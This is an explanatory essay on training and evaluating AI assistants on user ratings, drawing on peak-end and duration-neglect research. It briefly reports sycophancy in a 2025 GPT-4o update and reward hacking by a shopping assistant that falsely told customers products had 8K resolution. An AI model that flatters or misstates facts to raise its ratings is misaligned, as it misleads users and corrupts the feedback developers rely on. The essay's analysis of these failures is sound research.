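# Training and evaluating AI on user ratings when enjoyment in the moment and judgement afterwards disagree

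## What the two kinds of rating measure

Companies that build AI assistants train and test them partly on user ratings. These ratings depend on when developers ask for them, because people sometimes enjoy an activity while it lasts but think poorly of it afterwards, or the reverse. This choice of timing therefore partly determines what the assistant learns.

A user spends three hours one evening talking with an assistant about a shop she would like to open. She enjoys the conversation and clicks the thumbs-up when she closes the chat, but a week later she tells a friend that the evening was a waste. Which response the developer should train on depends partly on what happened during the week. She may remember only a few moments of the evening, she may have found out that the plan cannot work, or she may have learned nothing new and decided that she wants to spend her evenings differently.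 The thumbs-up and the complaint alone don't show which of these happened.

### When the question comes

Ratings differ in when a person gives them and in what the person knows by then.

| Rating | When the person gives it | What the person has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary | While the experience is going on | How it feels right now |
| Immediate | Directly after a reply or session, before its consequences are known | Fresh memory, and a guess at what will follow |
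| Retrospective | At any time after the end, seconds or months later | Memory, and anything learned since |
| Hindsight | After learning what the interaction led to | Memory and the outcome |

Retrospective ratings include both immediate and hindsight ratings. The woman planning to open a shop gave an immediate rating that night. Her later verdict is a hindsight rating only if she has learned how the plan turned out, which she may not have done even after a long delay. For example, someone who asks an assistant about pensions may wait thirty years to learn the outcome.

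A thumbs-up at the end of a chat is not a momentary rating. By then the chat is over and the user is judging it from memory, however fresh. The question differs as well: a momentary rating reports how the person feels, while a thumbs-up is a verdict on whether the reply or the session was any good. (A click on a single reply halfway through a conversation comes closer in time, but it is still a verdict on something finished.)

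AI research often blurs the distinction psychologists draw between living through something and remembering it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) refer to "in-the-moment" assessments, but the feedback they study comes at the end of the interaction. Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, likewise reports that users view certain harmful exchanges favourably "in the moment", but its evidence is thumbs-up clicks. This wording is fine for contrasting early and late verdicts, but it misleads readers who take it for the psychologists' distinction. Comparing a thumbs-up with a survey a week later does not show how the chat felt minute by minute.

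Immediate ratings also reflect a forecast. A user who has just received advice cannot yet know whether it was good, so her rating depends partly on how she expects it to turn out. Liang and colleagues use "foresight value" for the benefit a person expects, given her beliefs after the interaction. The assistant has just helped shape those beliefs, so the forecast is a weak check on the assistant.

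### How researchers collect each rating

Momentary ratings have to be collected during the experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe several ways to do this. In one experiment, people moved a sliding knob to show how they felt while watching short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation). In another, patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. Volunteers with a hand in painfully cold water used a "discomfort meter" from 0 (no pain at all) to 14 (intolerable pain).

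Constant reporting could change the experience, though in these studies it had little or no effect on how people later rated the whole episode. But the episodes were brief and the participants had nothing else to do, whereas someone writing messages to an assistant has less attention to spare for a slider.

Experience sampling suits ordinary life better. A beeper or phone prompts people at random times to note what they are doing and how they feel. This gives momentary ratings from real settings, but the interruptions are a burden and some participants drop out.

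The Day Reconstruction Method, described by Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, is a cheaper substitute. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes, most of them between 15 minutes and two hours long, then name each one and make private notes on what happened. The questions are in a second envelope, which respondents open only after finishing this diary, so that they don't tailor it to the questions. They then report when each episode began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom, and how strongly they felt each of twelve things, from "Enjoying myself" to "Impatient for it to end", on a scale from 0 to 6. The exercise takes 45 to 75 minutes.

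Strictly speaking, these ratings are retrospective, made a day later. People recall each episode in detail before they score it, which is meant to bring their ratings closer to momentary ones. In the companion article, *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), the same team compared the reports of 909 employed women with established results from experience sampling and found a close correspondence. The format could easily cover an evening with an AI assistant, since the 2004 form already lists "computer/internet/email" among the activities.

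End-of-session scores are the easiest ratings to collect, because the developer only has to add a thumbs-up button or a scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". But only some users respond, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who studied feedback on Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, caution that the mix of people who respond may shift over time.

A single score also leaves out most of what the person noticed. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), a data company's study from outside AI assistants, examined about 10,000 surveys that baseball fans filled in after a game. Fans rated their overall experience from 0 to 10 and explained the rating in writing. A language model that read only the explanations predicted the score to within one point about two-thirds of the time. Its large errors were usually underestimates, because many fans complained about queues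 or parking and still gave the day a high mark. The comments listed incidents while the score summarised the whole day, so neither could replace the other.

In a delayed survey, the developer asks users the same question again days or weeks later. This costs more, since the developer has to reach the same people twice and some will not reply. To count the answers as hindsight ratings, the developer must also ask what came of the interaction, because asking only "how was it?" after a week mixes answers from people who know the outcome with answers from people who don't.

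### Four senses of "utility"

For Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher to whom the title *Back to Bentham?* refers, utility meant pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word for whatever people's choices reveal that they want. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the two come apart, and they separate several meanings:

- Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is.
- Remembered utility is the value a person gives a past experience when looking back on it.
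- Predicted utility is how pleasant or unpleasant a person believes an experience will be.
- Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices.

Their own classification is slightly more tangled. They treat remembered utility as one of two ways of getting at experienced utility, the other being "instant utility", the quality of a single moment. Total experienced utility is then the momentary quality added up over the length of the experience. If u(t) is the quality at time t and the experience lasts until T, the simplest version is

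U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

Suppose the user's enjoyment was 4 for two hours and 1 for the third, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Her total enjoyment is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. A thumbs-up doesn't measure that total, because nobody asked her how much she was enjoying herself during the evening, and people don't add up their enjoyment afterwards.

The paper illustrates the gap between experience and choice with a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility. Ordinary people do remember, but they can only learn to seek an experience again as they remember it, with whatever errors memory has introduced.

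Developers already collect data on different items on this list. OpenAI says that before a launch it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The clicks are immediate ratings, so they mix remembered with predicted utility. Usage patterns show what people choose to do, which is evidence of decision utility. Neither measures the quality of a conversation from moment to moment. A user can also return every night to something she would rate badly both in the moment and afterwards.

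### From ratings to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Normally a designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for a good conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgements instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. People judge samples of the system's output, most often by picking the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The developer then adjusts the system so that the reward model scores its output higher. These steps can be repeated with new output and judgements.

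To turn choices into scores, most developers of reward models start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

R is the score that the reward model gives each output. If outputs A and B have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the rater picks A rises to about 73%, and if it scores three points higher, to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

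The formula has no term for when users are asked. Suppose nine in ten users prefer a long, entertaining chat to a short, useful one on the night, but a week later nine in ten prefer the short one. A developer who pools equal numbers of ratings from each time will get a reward model that scores the chats alike, although hardly anyone was indifferent at either time. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the difficulty to the method's origins. Reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards, such as the score in a game, but human preferences change over time, and a reward model has to reduce them to one number.

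Sharma and colleagues note that developers now train on synthetic data generated from written principles as well as on ratings. They add that human feedback still plays a central part and that most of the datasets capture short-term preferences.

A developer can also use ratings only to evaluate a finished model. If users overrate flattering replies, the evaluation will make a flattering model look somewhat better than it is, but it won't change the model. Training on the same ratings would reward the assistant for flattering more. Choosing which of several candidate models to release falls in between, because the developer optimises for the rating but has only a handful of options.

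In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both in its tests and as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a fuller explanation, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought the combination might be responsible, so the episode does not show the effect of the thumbs data alone.

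### Why optimisation widens the gap

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. One reason is that the harder a developer selects for high ratings, the more error those ratings contain. In a simple model, a reply's rating is its true worth plus an error. Across all possible replies, the worth and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero. A reply rated r is then worth r/2 on average, and the other half of the rating is error. A rating of 1 therefore overstates a reply's worth by 0.5 on average, while a rating of 4 overstates it by 2.

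The replies in that example improve, but training can make replies worse when that is the easiest way to raise the rating. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings, with a language model simulating the customers. In one exchange, the trained assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell until it was negative. Kaufmann and colleagues list cruder cases of such "reward hacking" from older systems, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

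Ratings collected a week later are also an imperfect measure. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule), so an assistant trained on late ratings might raise its ratings more with a warm goodbye than by improving the hour before it.

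## How memory sums up an experience

Someone who rates an experience after it has ended has to turn everything she remembers of it into one judgement. According to the peak-end rule, people do this mostly from two moments, the most intense one and the last one:

remembered value ≈ (peak + end) / 2.

"Peak" and "end" are the ratings the person gave, or would have given, at those two moments. In an unpleasant experience, the peak is the worst moment. The formula has no term for length, which is consistent with duration neglect, the finding that how long an experience lasted has little influence on how people rate it later.

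Two other formulas use every moment. People might add up the quality of each moment, which gives the total experienced utility U from the previous section. Or they might average that quality over the experience, which gives U / T, where T is the length of the experience.

Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, describe the two views of memory behind these formulas. Memory may work like a film, which keeps the whole course of an experience, or like a collection of snapshots, which leaves a person only a few moments to judge by. They also report the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's argument that the peak and the end should be the snapshots that count, because a person learns from the peak how good or how threatening such an experience can get, and from the end that she can come through it.

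When a developer collects ratings after a session, they reflect the whole session, apart from its length, if users average how they felt throughout. But a user who goes by the peak and the end may give a high rating to an hour that mostly bored her, provided it had one very good moment and finished well.

### Film clips

Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman published the first explicit test in 1993. It was the experiment from the previous section, in which people moved a slider while watching film clips and afterwards rated each clip as a whole. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) recount in *From Experience to Memory* that the best predictors of these overall ratings were the most extreme slider reading, the reading from the final moments, and a weighted average of the two.

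Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) note that a clip's length made little difference to its ratings, whether the clip was pleasant or unpleasant. Their paper, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, is a clinic study that also reviews the rule's limits. The result for pleasant clips matters because most of the later evidence comes from studies of pain.

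Using the slider barely affected the overall ratings, so it probably hadn't drawn people's attention to the peaks. Schäfer and colleagues also report that giving the overall rating sooner or later made no difference. But the clips were short and each was meant to evoke one kind of feeling, so the experiment couldn't show how people sum up an hour that moves between interest, irritation and relief.

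### Cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) put participants through two painful trials. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature gradually rose to 15°C. For most of them, the warmer water still hurt, but distinctly less. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority, about 69%, picked the long one.

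Some invented discomfort scores show why this is odd. Suppose a participant's discomfort is a steady 8 for the first 60 seconds and a steady 5 for the extra 30. The short trial then contains 60 × 8 = 480 units of discomfort, and the long trial contains 480 + 30 × 5 = 630. Anyone who wanted to suffer less would repeat the short trial. But the short trial has a peak-end score of 8 and the long trial has a score of (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5, so the participant remembers the long trial as milder.

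The average also falls, from 8 to 7 (630 / 90). A participant who remembered every second perfectly and then averaged would therefore also choose the long trial. The experiment is strong evidence that people don't add up their discomfort, but it can't show whether they average it or go by the peak and the end. Two more invented trials would distinguish between these possibilities.

| Trial (invented scores) | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
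|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds at 8 | 480 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 seconds at 8, then 30 at 5 | 630 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 30 seconds at 5, then 60 at 8 | 630 | 7 | 8 |
| 60 seconds at 8, then 300 at 5 | 1,980 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Moving the milder half-minute to the start leaves the average at 7 but raises the peak-end score back to 8. If the milder part stays at the end but lasts five minutes, the average falls to 5.5 and the peak-end score stays at 6.5.

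Schäfer and colleagues report that the participants judged the lengths of the two trials correctly and still rated the long one as less painful. People can therefore know how long an experience lasted and give that little weight when they rate it. Li and colleagues cite work in which duration began to affect people's judgements again once something drew attention to it, or once people saw the episode as one long event with a clear start and finish. A survey that opens with "You spent three hours in this chat" might therefore get different answers from one that doesn't mention the time.

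### Colonoscopies

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied the question in hospital patients having a colonoscopy or lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain minute by minute and, within an hour of the procedure's end, rated the total amount they had felt, according to Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) in *Mental effort and discomfort*.

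Patients' ratings of their total pain followed the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes, as Armitage (2025) explains in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*. The procedures varied a great deal in length, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly unpleasant. This is more striking because Redelmeier and Kahneman had asked for the total, which should grow with time. Adding the average of the minute-by-minute reports predicted the ratings slightly better, so patients' memories also reflected some of the pain at other times.

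Patients whose procedures ended badly may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their memories. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman published one in 2003. Coglode's *Peak-End Rule*, a summary for designers, reports 682 patients but misattributes the trial to the cold-water paper. One group had a standard colonoscopy. For the other group, the doctor prolonged the procedure by briefly keeping the tip of the instrument still in the rectum at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than having it move.

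Armitage reports that patients in the longer procedure felt less pain in the final moments and rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant. They also came back for a repeat colonoscopy at a significantly higher rate. A small change to the ending had therefore affected what people did later as well as what they told a researcher. The patients did not know that the doctor had prolonged the procedure, and nobody knows whether the effect would survive telling them. (Whether doctors should do this at all is a question for the section on which rating measures what matters.)

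Like the cold-water experiment, the trial doesn't show whether patients averaged their pain or gave extra weight to the end. Adding a few mild minutes at the end lowers both the average and the final pain, so patients who averaged their pain would also have remembered the longer procedure more favourably.

### Does the order matter?

Reordering an experience without changing its contents avoids this difficulty because the average stays the same. The closest tests of this come from studies of learning, which Hsu and colleagues describe. Finn first applied the cold-water design to vocabulary. Participants learned a short list of hard English–Spanish word pairs and a longer list with the same number of equally hard pairs followed by some easier ones. They preferred to repeat the longer list and remembered it as less difficult.

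Finn and Miele then varied where the easy problems came in a mathematics test. People preferred tests with the easy problems at the start or end to tests with them in the middle. A plain average would not predict this because it ignores order, and the peak-end rule does not predict the preference for an easy start either. Hsu and colleagues add that performance also varied with the order, so participants may simply have preferred the tests they had done better on.

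In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) used sequences short enough for people to hold easily in mind. First, 66 heterosexual men rated several hundred photographs of women one at a time. On a later day they saw some of the photographs again, for 1.3 seconds each, in sequences of four, and rated their satisfaction with each sequence. The average of the individual ratings predicted the sequence ratings better than the peak-end score, although the peak and the end still helped.

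The size of the task may explain some of this. Lim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the peak-end pattern disappeared when people watched a simple sequence without distraction, or saw the values in a graph instead of a row of numbers. People may average the whole sequence when they can take it all in, and rely on the peak and the end when they can't.

### Peak-end scores against plain averages

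*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the largest test of the rule here, combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. Peak-end scores correlated with later ratings at r = 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), on a scale where 0 means the score doesn't help predict the rating and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes along with the score, about a third. The length of the experience had essentially no effect on ratings.

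Peak-end scores also predicted ratings better than the opening moment, the least intense moment, the trend over the experience or its variability, but the plain average had a comparable effect. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence for duration neglect and much weaker evidence that people use the peak and the end in particular. Survey designers can more safely rely on duration neglect.

Averages and peak-end scores are hard to tell apart because they usually rise and fall together. A song with a thrilling climax, for example, tends to be fairly exciting throughout. Schäfer and colleagues had this problem when they played 11 complete songs to 54 students. The students moved a slider to show how strong their emotions were, and a computer recorded its position ten times a second. After hearing all the songs, the students listened to a 20-second excerpt of each as a reminder and rated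 the song's overall intensity.

The average of the slider readings correlated with the overall rating at 0.805, and the peak-end score at 0.784. The average and the peak-end score correlated with each other at 0.897. When Schäfer and colleagues entered both into a regression, which weighs several predictors against one another, the average got the larger weight (0.59 against 0.26), but the peak-end score still improved the prediction. They concluded that listeners probably keep a running average and give some moments extra weight. The listeners rated how strong the emotions were, not how pleasant, so the result may not carry over to enjoyment.

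Hsu and colleagues found much the same with an unpleasant task. They had 401 participants, recruited at a Canadian university, add numbers in their heads and report their discomfort from 1 to 7 about once a minute. The task ran for five to nine rounds, with the hardest round always somewhere in the middle. A few minutes later, participants rated their total discomfort.

The peak and end together accounted for 73% of the variation in those ratings. The average alone did about as well, with a correlation of 0.86. Adding the average to the peak and end improved the prediction by 3.8 percentage points, and adding the peak and end to the average improved it by 2.4. Each measure adds a little information to the other, but either is enough for most purposes. The length of the task had almost no correlation with remembered discomfort (−0.03).

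The same experiment suggests that remembered discomfort is a poor guide to what people will choose. Peak and end discomfort explained only 5% of the variation in how willing participants were to do another such task. How well they thought they had done explained a further 8%, but their actual accuracy did not reliably explain any more. So a user may come back to a tool because she felt competent using it, regardless of how much effort she remembers.

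The overlap also has a theoretical basis. Lim and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Cojuharenco and Ryvkin that the peak-end rule and simple averaging coincide when people react differently to the same things and feelings persist from one moment to the next. Both conditions are common. A person who reacts strongly to everything will have a high peak, a high end and a high average. If feelings linger, the last moment also includes some of the feeling from earlier moments.

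Ordinary surveys make it even harder to tell which part of an experience shaped the overall judgement. Li and colleagues asked 324 outpatients at a hospital in Xinjiang, China, about separate parts of their visit, a median of 4.1 minutes after the consultation. Trust in the doctor correlated at 0.861 with ratings of the end of the visit, 0.839 with ratings of the consultation process, and 0.830 with ratings of the moments the researchers had picked out as likely peaks. These gaps are too small to show that the ending mattered most. The patients also answered everything in one sitting, so a good general impression could have raised all their answers.

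### Varied experiences and whole days

Pain in cold water has one dimension and an obvious end. Most experiences are more complicated, and for these the average of the moment-to-moment ratings tends to better predict how people remember the experience. Strijbosch and colleagues showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which the viewer is an android that two scientists have just woken. The scientists are delighted at first, but then one kills the other and unplugs the viewer.

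The students retold the story and rated how they had felt overall. They then rated each part of their retelling, which gave about 11 ratings per person. Immediately after the film, the most positive moment predicted the overall rating best, accounting for 42% of the variation, against 29% for the average rating. When the students rated the film again about a week later, the average accounted for 46%, the peak-end score for 29% and the most positive moment for 24%. The ending alone did not reliably predict the overall rating at either time, even though it depicted the viewer's own death.

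This is suggestive, but 40 people is a small sample for ranking so many predictors. The "momentary" ratings also came from memory, since the students gave them after the film had finished. Strijbosch and colleagues chose this method to avoid interrupting the film, and they count it as a substantial limitation. The method may have favoured the average, because someone who has just rated the whole film may adjust her ratings of the parts to match.

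The evidence against the peak-end rule is stronger for whole days. In *Evaluating multiepisode events* (2009), Miron-Shatz used the Day Reconstruction Method, the episode-by-episode diary from the previous section. According to Li and colleagues' summary of her three national samples, the best predictor of how people rated a day was the duration-weighted average of its episodes, in which a three-hour episode counts three times as much as a one-hour episode. People largely ignored how the day had ended, and peaks mattered mainly when people were comparing one day with another.

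That result also limits how far duration neglect applies. People may give little weight to how long an experience lasts and still take account of how much of it was good. In a day with six pleasant hours and two bad ones, the pleasant hours count for more because there are more of them. A pure peak-end score would be the same if the proportions were reversed but the peak and end stayed the same.

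It is less clear why the end of a day should matter so little. Li and colleagues suggest that everyday pleasant episodes often trail off, whereas a painful procedure stops at a definite moment. Most days end with something like brushing one's teeth. A day is also far too long to hold in mind at once. If people used the peak and the end only when their memory was overloaded, days should show the pattern strongly. Schäfer and colleagues propose that people keep a running average, which would explain why days don't. A person who updates her impression as the day goes on doesn't need to store every episode.

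Holidays give similar results. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) studied holidays of 2 to 16 days. According to Li and colleagues, people's average happiness over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy they remembered being, both straight after the holiday and a month later.

These group results can hide large differences between people. In *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People's Experiences?*, Leertouwer, Schuurman and Vermunt (2022) reanalysed data from 92 students who had reported their feelings three times a day for 14 days and then rated the whole fortnight. They tested each student separately and found that the later rating was statistically compatible with the plain average of the momentary ratings for 46 students on positive feelings and 56 on negative feelings.

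Later ratings may still differ from the momentary average even if the two are statistically compatible, because with at most 42 reports per person, and often fewer, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Across the group, later ratings of negative feelings were about 0.4 points higher than the momentary average on a five-point scale, while the gap for positive feelings was close to zero. Some of the gap may come from the questions, since the final questionnaire asked about ten specific feelings of each kind and the daily one asked about positive and negative emotions in general.

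Leertouwer and colleagues suspect that vague questions add to the differences. People asked how excited they felt "last week" can each sum up the week in their own way, while asking how excited they felt on average leaves them less choice. Work on well-being by Back (2025) supports the general point, because the influence of peaks and ends depended on whether the later question was global or more specific, and on whether a "peak" meant a single moment, a day or a week.

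An evening with an AI assistant is more like these cases than like holding a hand in cold water. It is usually mild and varied, and it often tails off when the user gets tired or has what she needs. On this evidence, her later rating would probably follow the evening's average about as closely as it follows the peak and the end, although none of these studies involved an assistant.

### Weeks later

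The peak-end pattern also seems to fade. Geng, Chen, Lam and Zheng (2013) followed people after holidays. According to Strijbosch and colleagues, peaks and ends predicted how people rated the holiday one day and three weeks after it ended, but not seven weeks after. The study had too few time points to show when between three and seven weeks the change happened.

According to Li and colleagues, the change occurs because people recall particular episodes soon after an event, such as the storm on the last night, but later rely more on general knowledge of what such an event is like. Someone who has forgotten most of a beach holiday still knows that she likes the beach. Similarly, a user rating a single chat from two months ago may rely largely on her general opinion of the assistant.

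The studies disagree about how fast this happens. Strijbosch and colleagues found that the average became the better predictor of ratings within about a week of a 14-minute film. The holidays lasted a week or more, which may be why their peaks and ends stayed influential for longer. Fredrickson and Kahneman found that delay made no difference to ratings of film clips. So no single interval separates ratings that follow the peak and the end from ratings that don't. The pattern is usually strongest when a user gives a thumbs-up straight after a chat, and has probably faded by the time of a survey some months later.

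### A word-learning app

In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) tested the rule using MaiMemo, a commercial Chinese app for learning vocabulary. In their first experiment, 32 students learned either four words or eight. The app then showed a page announcing that they had finished, followed by a check-in page that recorded the day's study. The students watched a replay of their screen, rated how each page had made them feel, and then rated the whole experience from 1 to 9.

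The eight-word task took 115 seconds on average and the four-word task took 61, but the overall ratings were similar, at 6.69 and 7.00. This looks like duration neglect, but the evidence is weak. With 16 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. The longer task also involved more work and perhaps a greater sense of achievement, and their effects on the ratings could have cancelled out.

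The peak-end score correlated much more strongly with the overall rating (0.761) than the average across pages did (0.314), and the difference was statistically significant. This result differs from those of the other studies that compared the two directly.

| Study | Experience | Variation explained by peak and end | Variation explained by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | Songs | 61% | 65% |
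| Hsu and colleagues | Mental arithmetic | 73% | 74% |
| Strijbosch and colleagues | Virtual-reality film, a week later | 29% | 46% |
| Xie and Li | Word-learning app | 58% | 10% |

(The figures for songs, and for the average in mental arithmetic, are squares of the published correlations.)

The method may account for part of the difference. Xie and Li's average counted every page equally, though a page viewed for two seconds perhaps should count less than one viewed for twenty. The students also gave their overall rating just after rating the last page, and Xie and Li acknowledge that having that page fresh in mind could explain some of the result. The studies of songs and arithmetic, in which people reported their feelings live, are better evidence about the average.

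Xie and Li's second experiment changed the pages, so it gives better evidence about cause and effect. Another 56 students learned eight words each. The researchers redesigned the completion page for some of them, the check-in page for others, and both pages or neither for the rest. The new versions had brighter colours and a friendly cartoon character. Xie and Li treated the completion page as the likely peak, although only 6 of the 16 students who learned eight words in the first experiment had felt best on that page.

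Students who saw the plain pages rated the experience 1.60 on a scale from −4 to 4. Redesigning only the completion page raised the rating to 2.60, and redesigning only the check-in page raised it to 2.69. Redesigning both raised it to 2.87, which was not reliably higher than with one page redesigned. If the rule held exactly and the two pages were the peak and the end, the gain from redesigning both should have equaled the sum of the separate gains. Xie and Li suggest that ratings may have been near a ceiling, or that people can take in only so many pleasant cues.

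Students who saw both new pages also recalled more of the words (95.6%) than those who saw the plain pages (87.6%). This is puzzling because the new pages appeared after the students had finished learning. The cartoons may have put them in a better mood for the test, or the difference may be due to chance, since it was only just statistically significant. Xie and Li call the result preliminary.

Students rated the session more highly because of two screens that came after the last word, although the part in which they learned stayed the same.

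## Other reasons why the two ratings disagree

Xie and Li could trace the higher ratings to the two new screens because they had changed nothing else. A developer comparing a thumbs-up with a survey answer from the following week can't be sure that only one thing differs. Memory and later discoveries may play a part, and the survey may also have asked a different question or reached mainly the users who were annoyed enough to reply. These causes can act together, and the developer can't tell from the size of the gap which of them produced it.

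These causes can also cancel out. Suppose a user learns that some advice was wrong, which lowers her rating by two points, but has also forgotten how tedious it was to get the advice, which raises it by two. Her two ratings match, even though both causes affected the second. In Noponen's Finnish thesis, *Ovatko muistot yhdenmukaisia suhteessa kokemukseen?*, people rated a website while they used it and again afterwards, and the ratings mostly agreed. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nothing changed between the two ratings.

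### Distortion by memory

Faulty memory can make a retrospective rating a worse measure of how a session felt. Bruun and Ahm (2015), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared the emotions people reported while using a system with those they reported afterwards. The two differed significantly, and in the more unpleasant of two conditions the later ratings were overestimates. Memory is one possible cause of such a gap. Aldrovandi and colleagues tested its effect more directly. They changed how easily people could remember particular items in a sequence, and this changed how people later evaluated the sequence.

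A developer can also do the reverse and help users remember. In cued-recall debriefing, a researcher replays the session to the user before asking about it. *Do You Feel the Same?* (Bruun, Law and colleagues, 2021) reports that this brings back emotional responses comparable to those during the session. Chats suit the method because the transcript already exists. The developer could ask a random half of users to reread their chat before the later survey. If their later ratings are closer to their original ratings than the other half's are, forgetting caused part of the gap.

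But a replay can't make users forget what they have learned since. A user who knows the advice failed will probably read the transcript looking for the mistake, and one who doesn't may still spot an error she missed the first time. The replay may also work less well after a long gap or when the user starts in a different mood, the two problems Bruun and colleagues examined.

### New information

Suppose the assistant told the woman planning a shop that she could serve coffee without a licence, and the council has since told her otherwise. She may lower her rating even if she remembers the evening perfectly. Her discovery is a reason to doubt the immediate rating as a measure of how good the advice was, but not to doubt a momentary rating, because she did enjoy the evening.

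Information about a product can lower its ratings even when the product stays the same. In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Rossi and Schleef studied ratings from 1995 to 2019 on MovieLens, a film recommendation website, before and after the Academy Award nominations. Across about 497,000 ratings, those of nominated films fell by 0.018 stars relative to those of other films. When they compared users with similar tastes who had rated the same film before and after its nomination, the drop was mostly between 0.03 and 0.05 stars. They attribute the drop to disappointment, because a nomination raises people's expectations and the film then fails to meet them.

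The data show when people rated a film but not when they watched it. Some users may have watched the film before the nomination, heard the news, and then judged their memory of it by a higher standard. Rossi and Schleef can't rule this out, but the drop grew to 0.033 stars when they left out the first 15 days after the nominations, when more of the raters had probably seen the film before the news. This is indirect evidence that disappointed expectations caused the drop. Developers who send a late survey have the same difficulty, since they know when the user answered but not when she learned the outcome.

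These effects are tiny, and a nomination doesn't prove that anyone was wrong. A user who has lost money on bad advice has a much stronger reason to change her rating, but the film data can't show how much she would change it.

A developer can isolate the effect of new information by withholding the outcome from some users. This is easiest for questions with checkable answers, such as a calculation or a historical date. All users rate the reply at the end of the session and again a week later, but only a random half see the correct answer before the second rating. Both halves have the same time to forget, so the difference between them comes from the new information. With real plans, users find out the outcome for themselves, and the developer can only ask what they have learned. Comparing those who know the outcome with those who don't gives weaker evidence, because people who found out quickly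 may differ in other ways.

A bad outcome can also lead users to underrate good advice afterwards. If a flood closes the shop, its owner may mark down advice that was sound when she got it.

### A different question or standard

People are usually asked how pleasant something is while they are doing it, but afterwards they are more often asked whether it was useful, meaningful or worth the effort. A student who has an assistant quiz her for an hour rather than write her essay for her may be miserable throughout but glad of it the next day. Neither rating is wrong, because they measure different things.

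People can answer two questions differently even in one sitting. In the baseball surveys from the first section, Hong and colleagues found that the better language models came within one point of a fan's score in 83% to 86% of cases when the comments were clearly positive, but in only 42% to 44% when the comments mentioned problems such as queues. One explanation is that fans base the score on their general feeling about the day, which a win can improve even if the queues were long.

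Hong and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the gap, including that the models may read complaints too harshly and that fans may inflate their scores. The surveys also compare comments with a score, not pleasure with worth. They do show that a gap can arise without any delay.

Developers can separate the effect of changing the question from the effect of the delay by asking both questions at both times. Suppose a user rates her enjoyment at 8 on the night of the chat and 7 a week later, and rates how worthwhile the chat was at 5 that night and 4 a week later. If the developer had asked only about enjoyment that night and only about worth a week later, the rating would have dropped four points, three from the change of question and one from the delay. People who answer both questions together may adjust one answer to fit the other, so it is safer to give each question to a different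 random group and compare the averages.

Users may apply a different standard the second time they rate a chat, even if the question is worded the same. "How good was this chat?" may mean "Did I have fun?" at midnight and "Did it get me anywhere?" on Monday morning. More specific questions leave less room for this shift.

### A changed rater

A person with the same information, answering the same question, can still rate a session differently later because she has changed. Sometimes only her mood has changed. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recount the history of their idea that people use their current mood as information when making broad judgements. In their best-known study, from 1983, they telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the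 weather. Larger attempts to repeat this result have found weaker effects or none.

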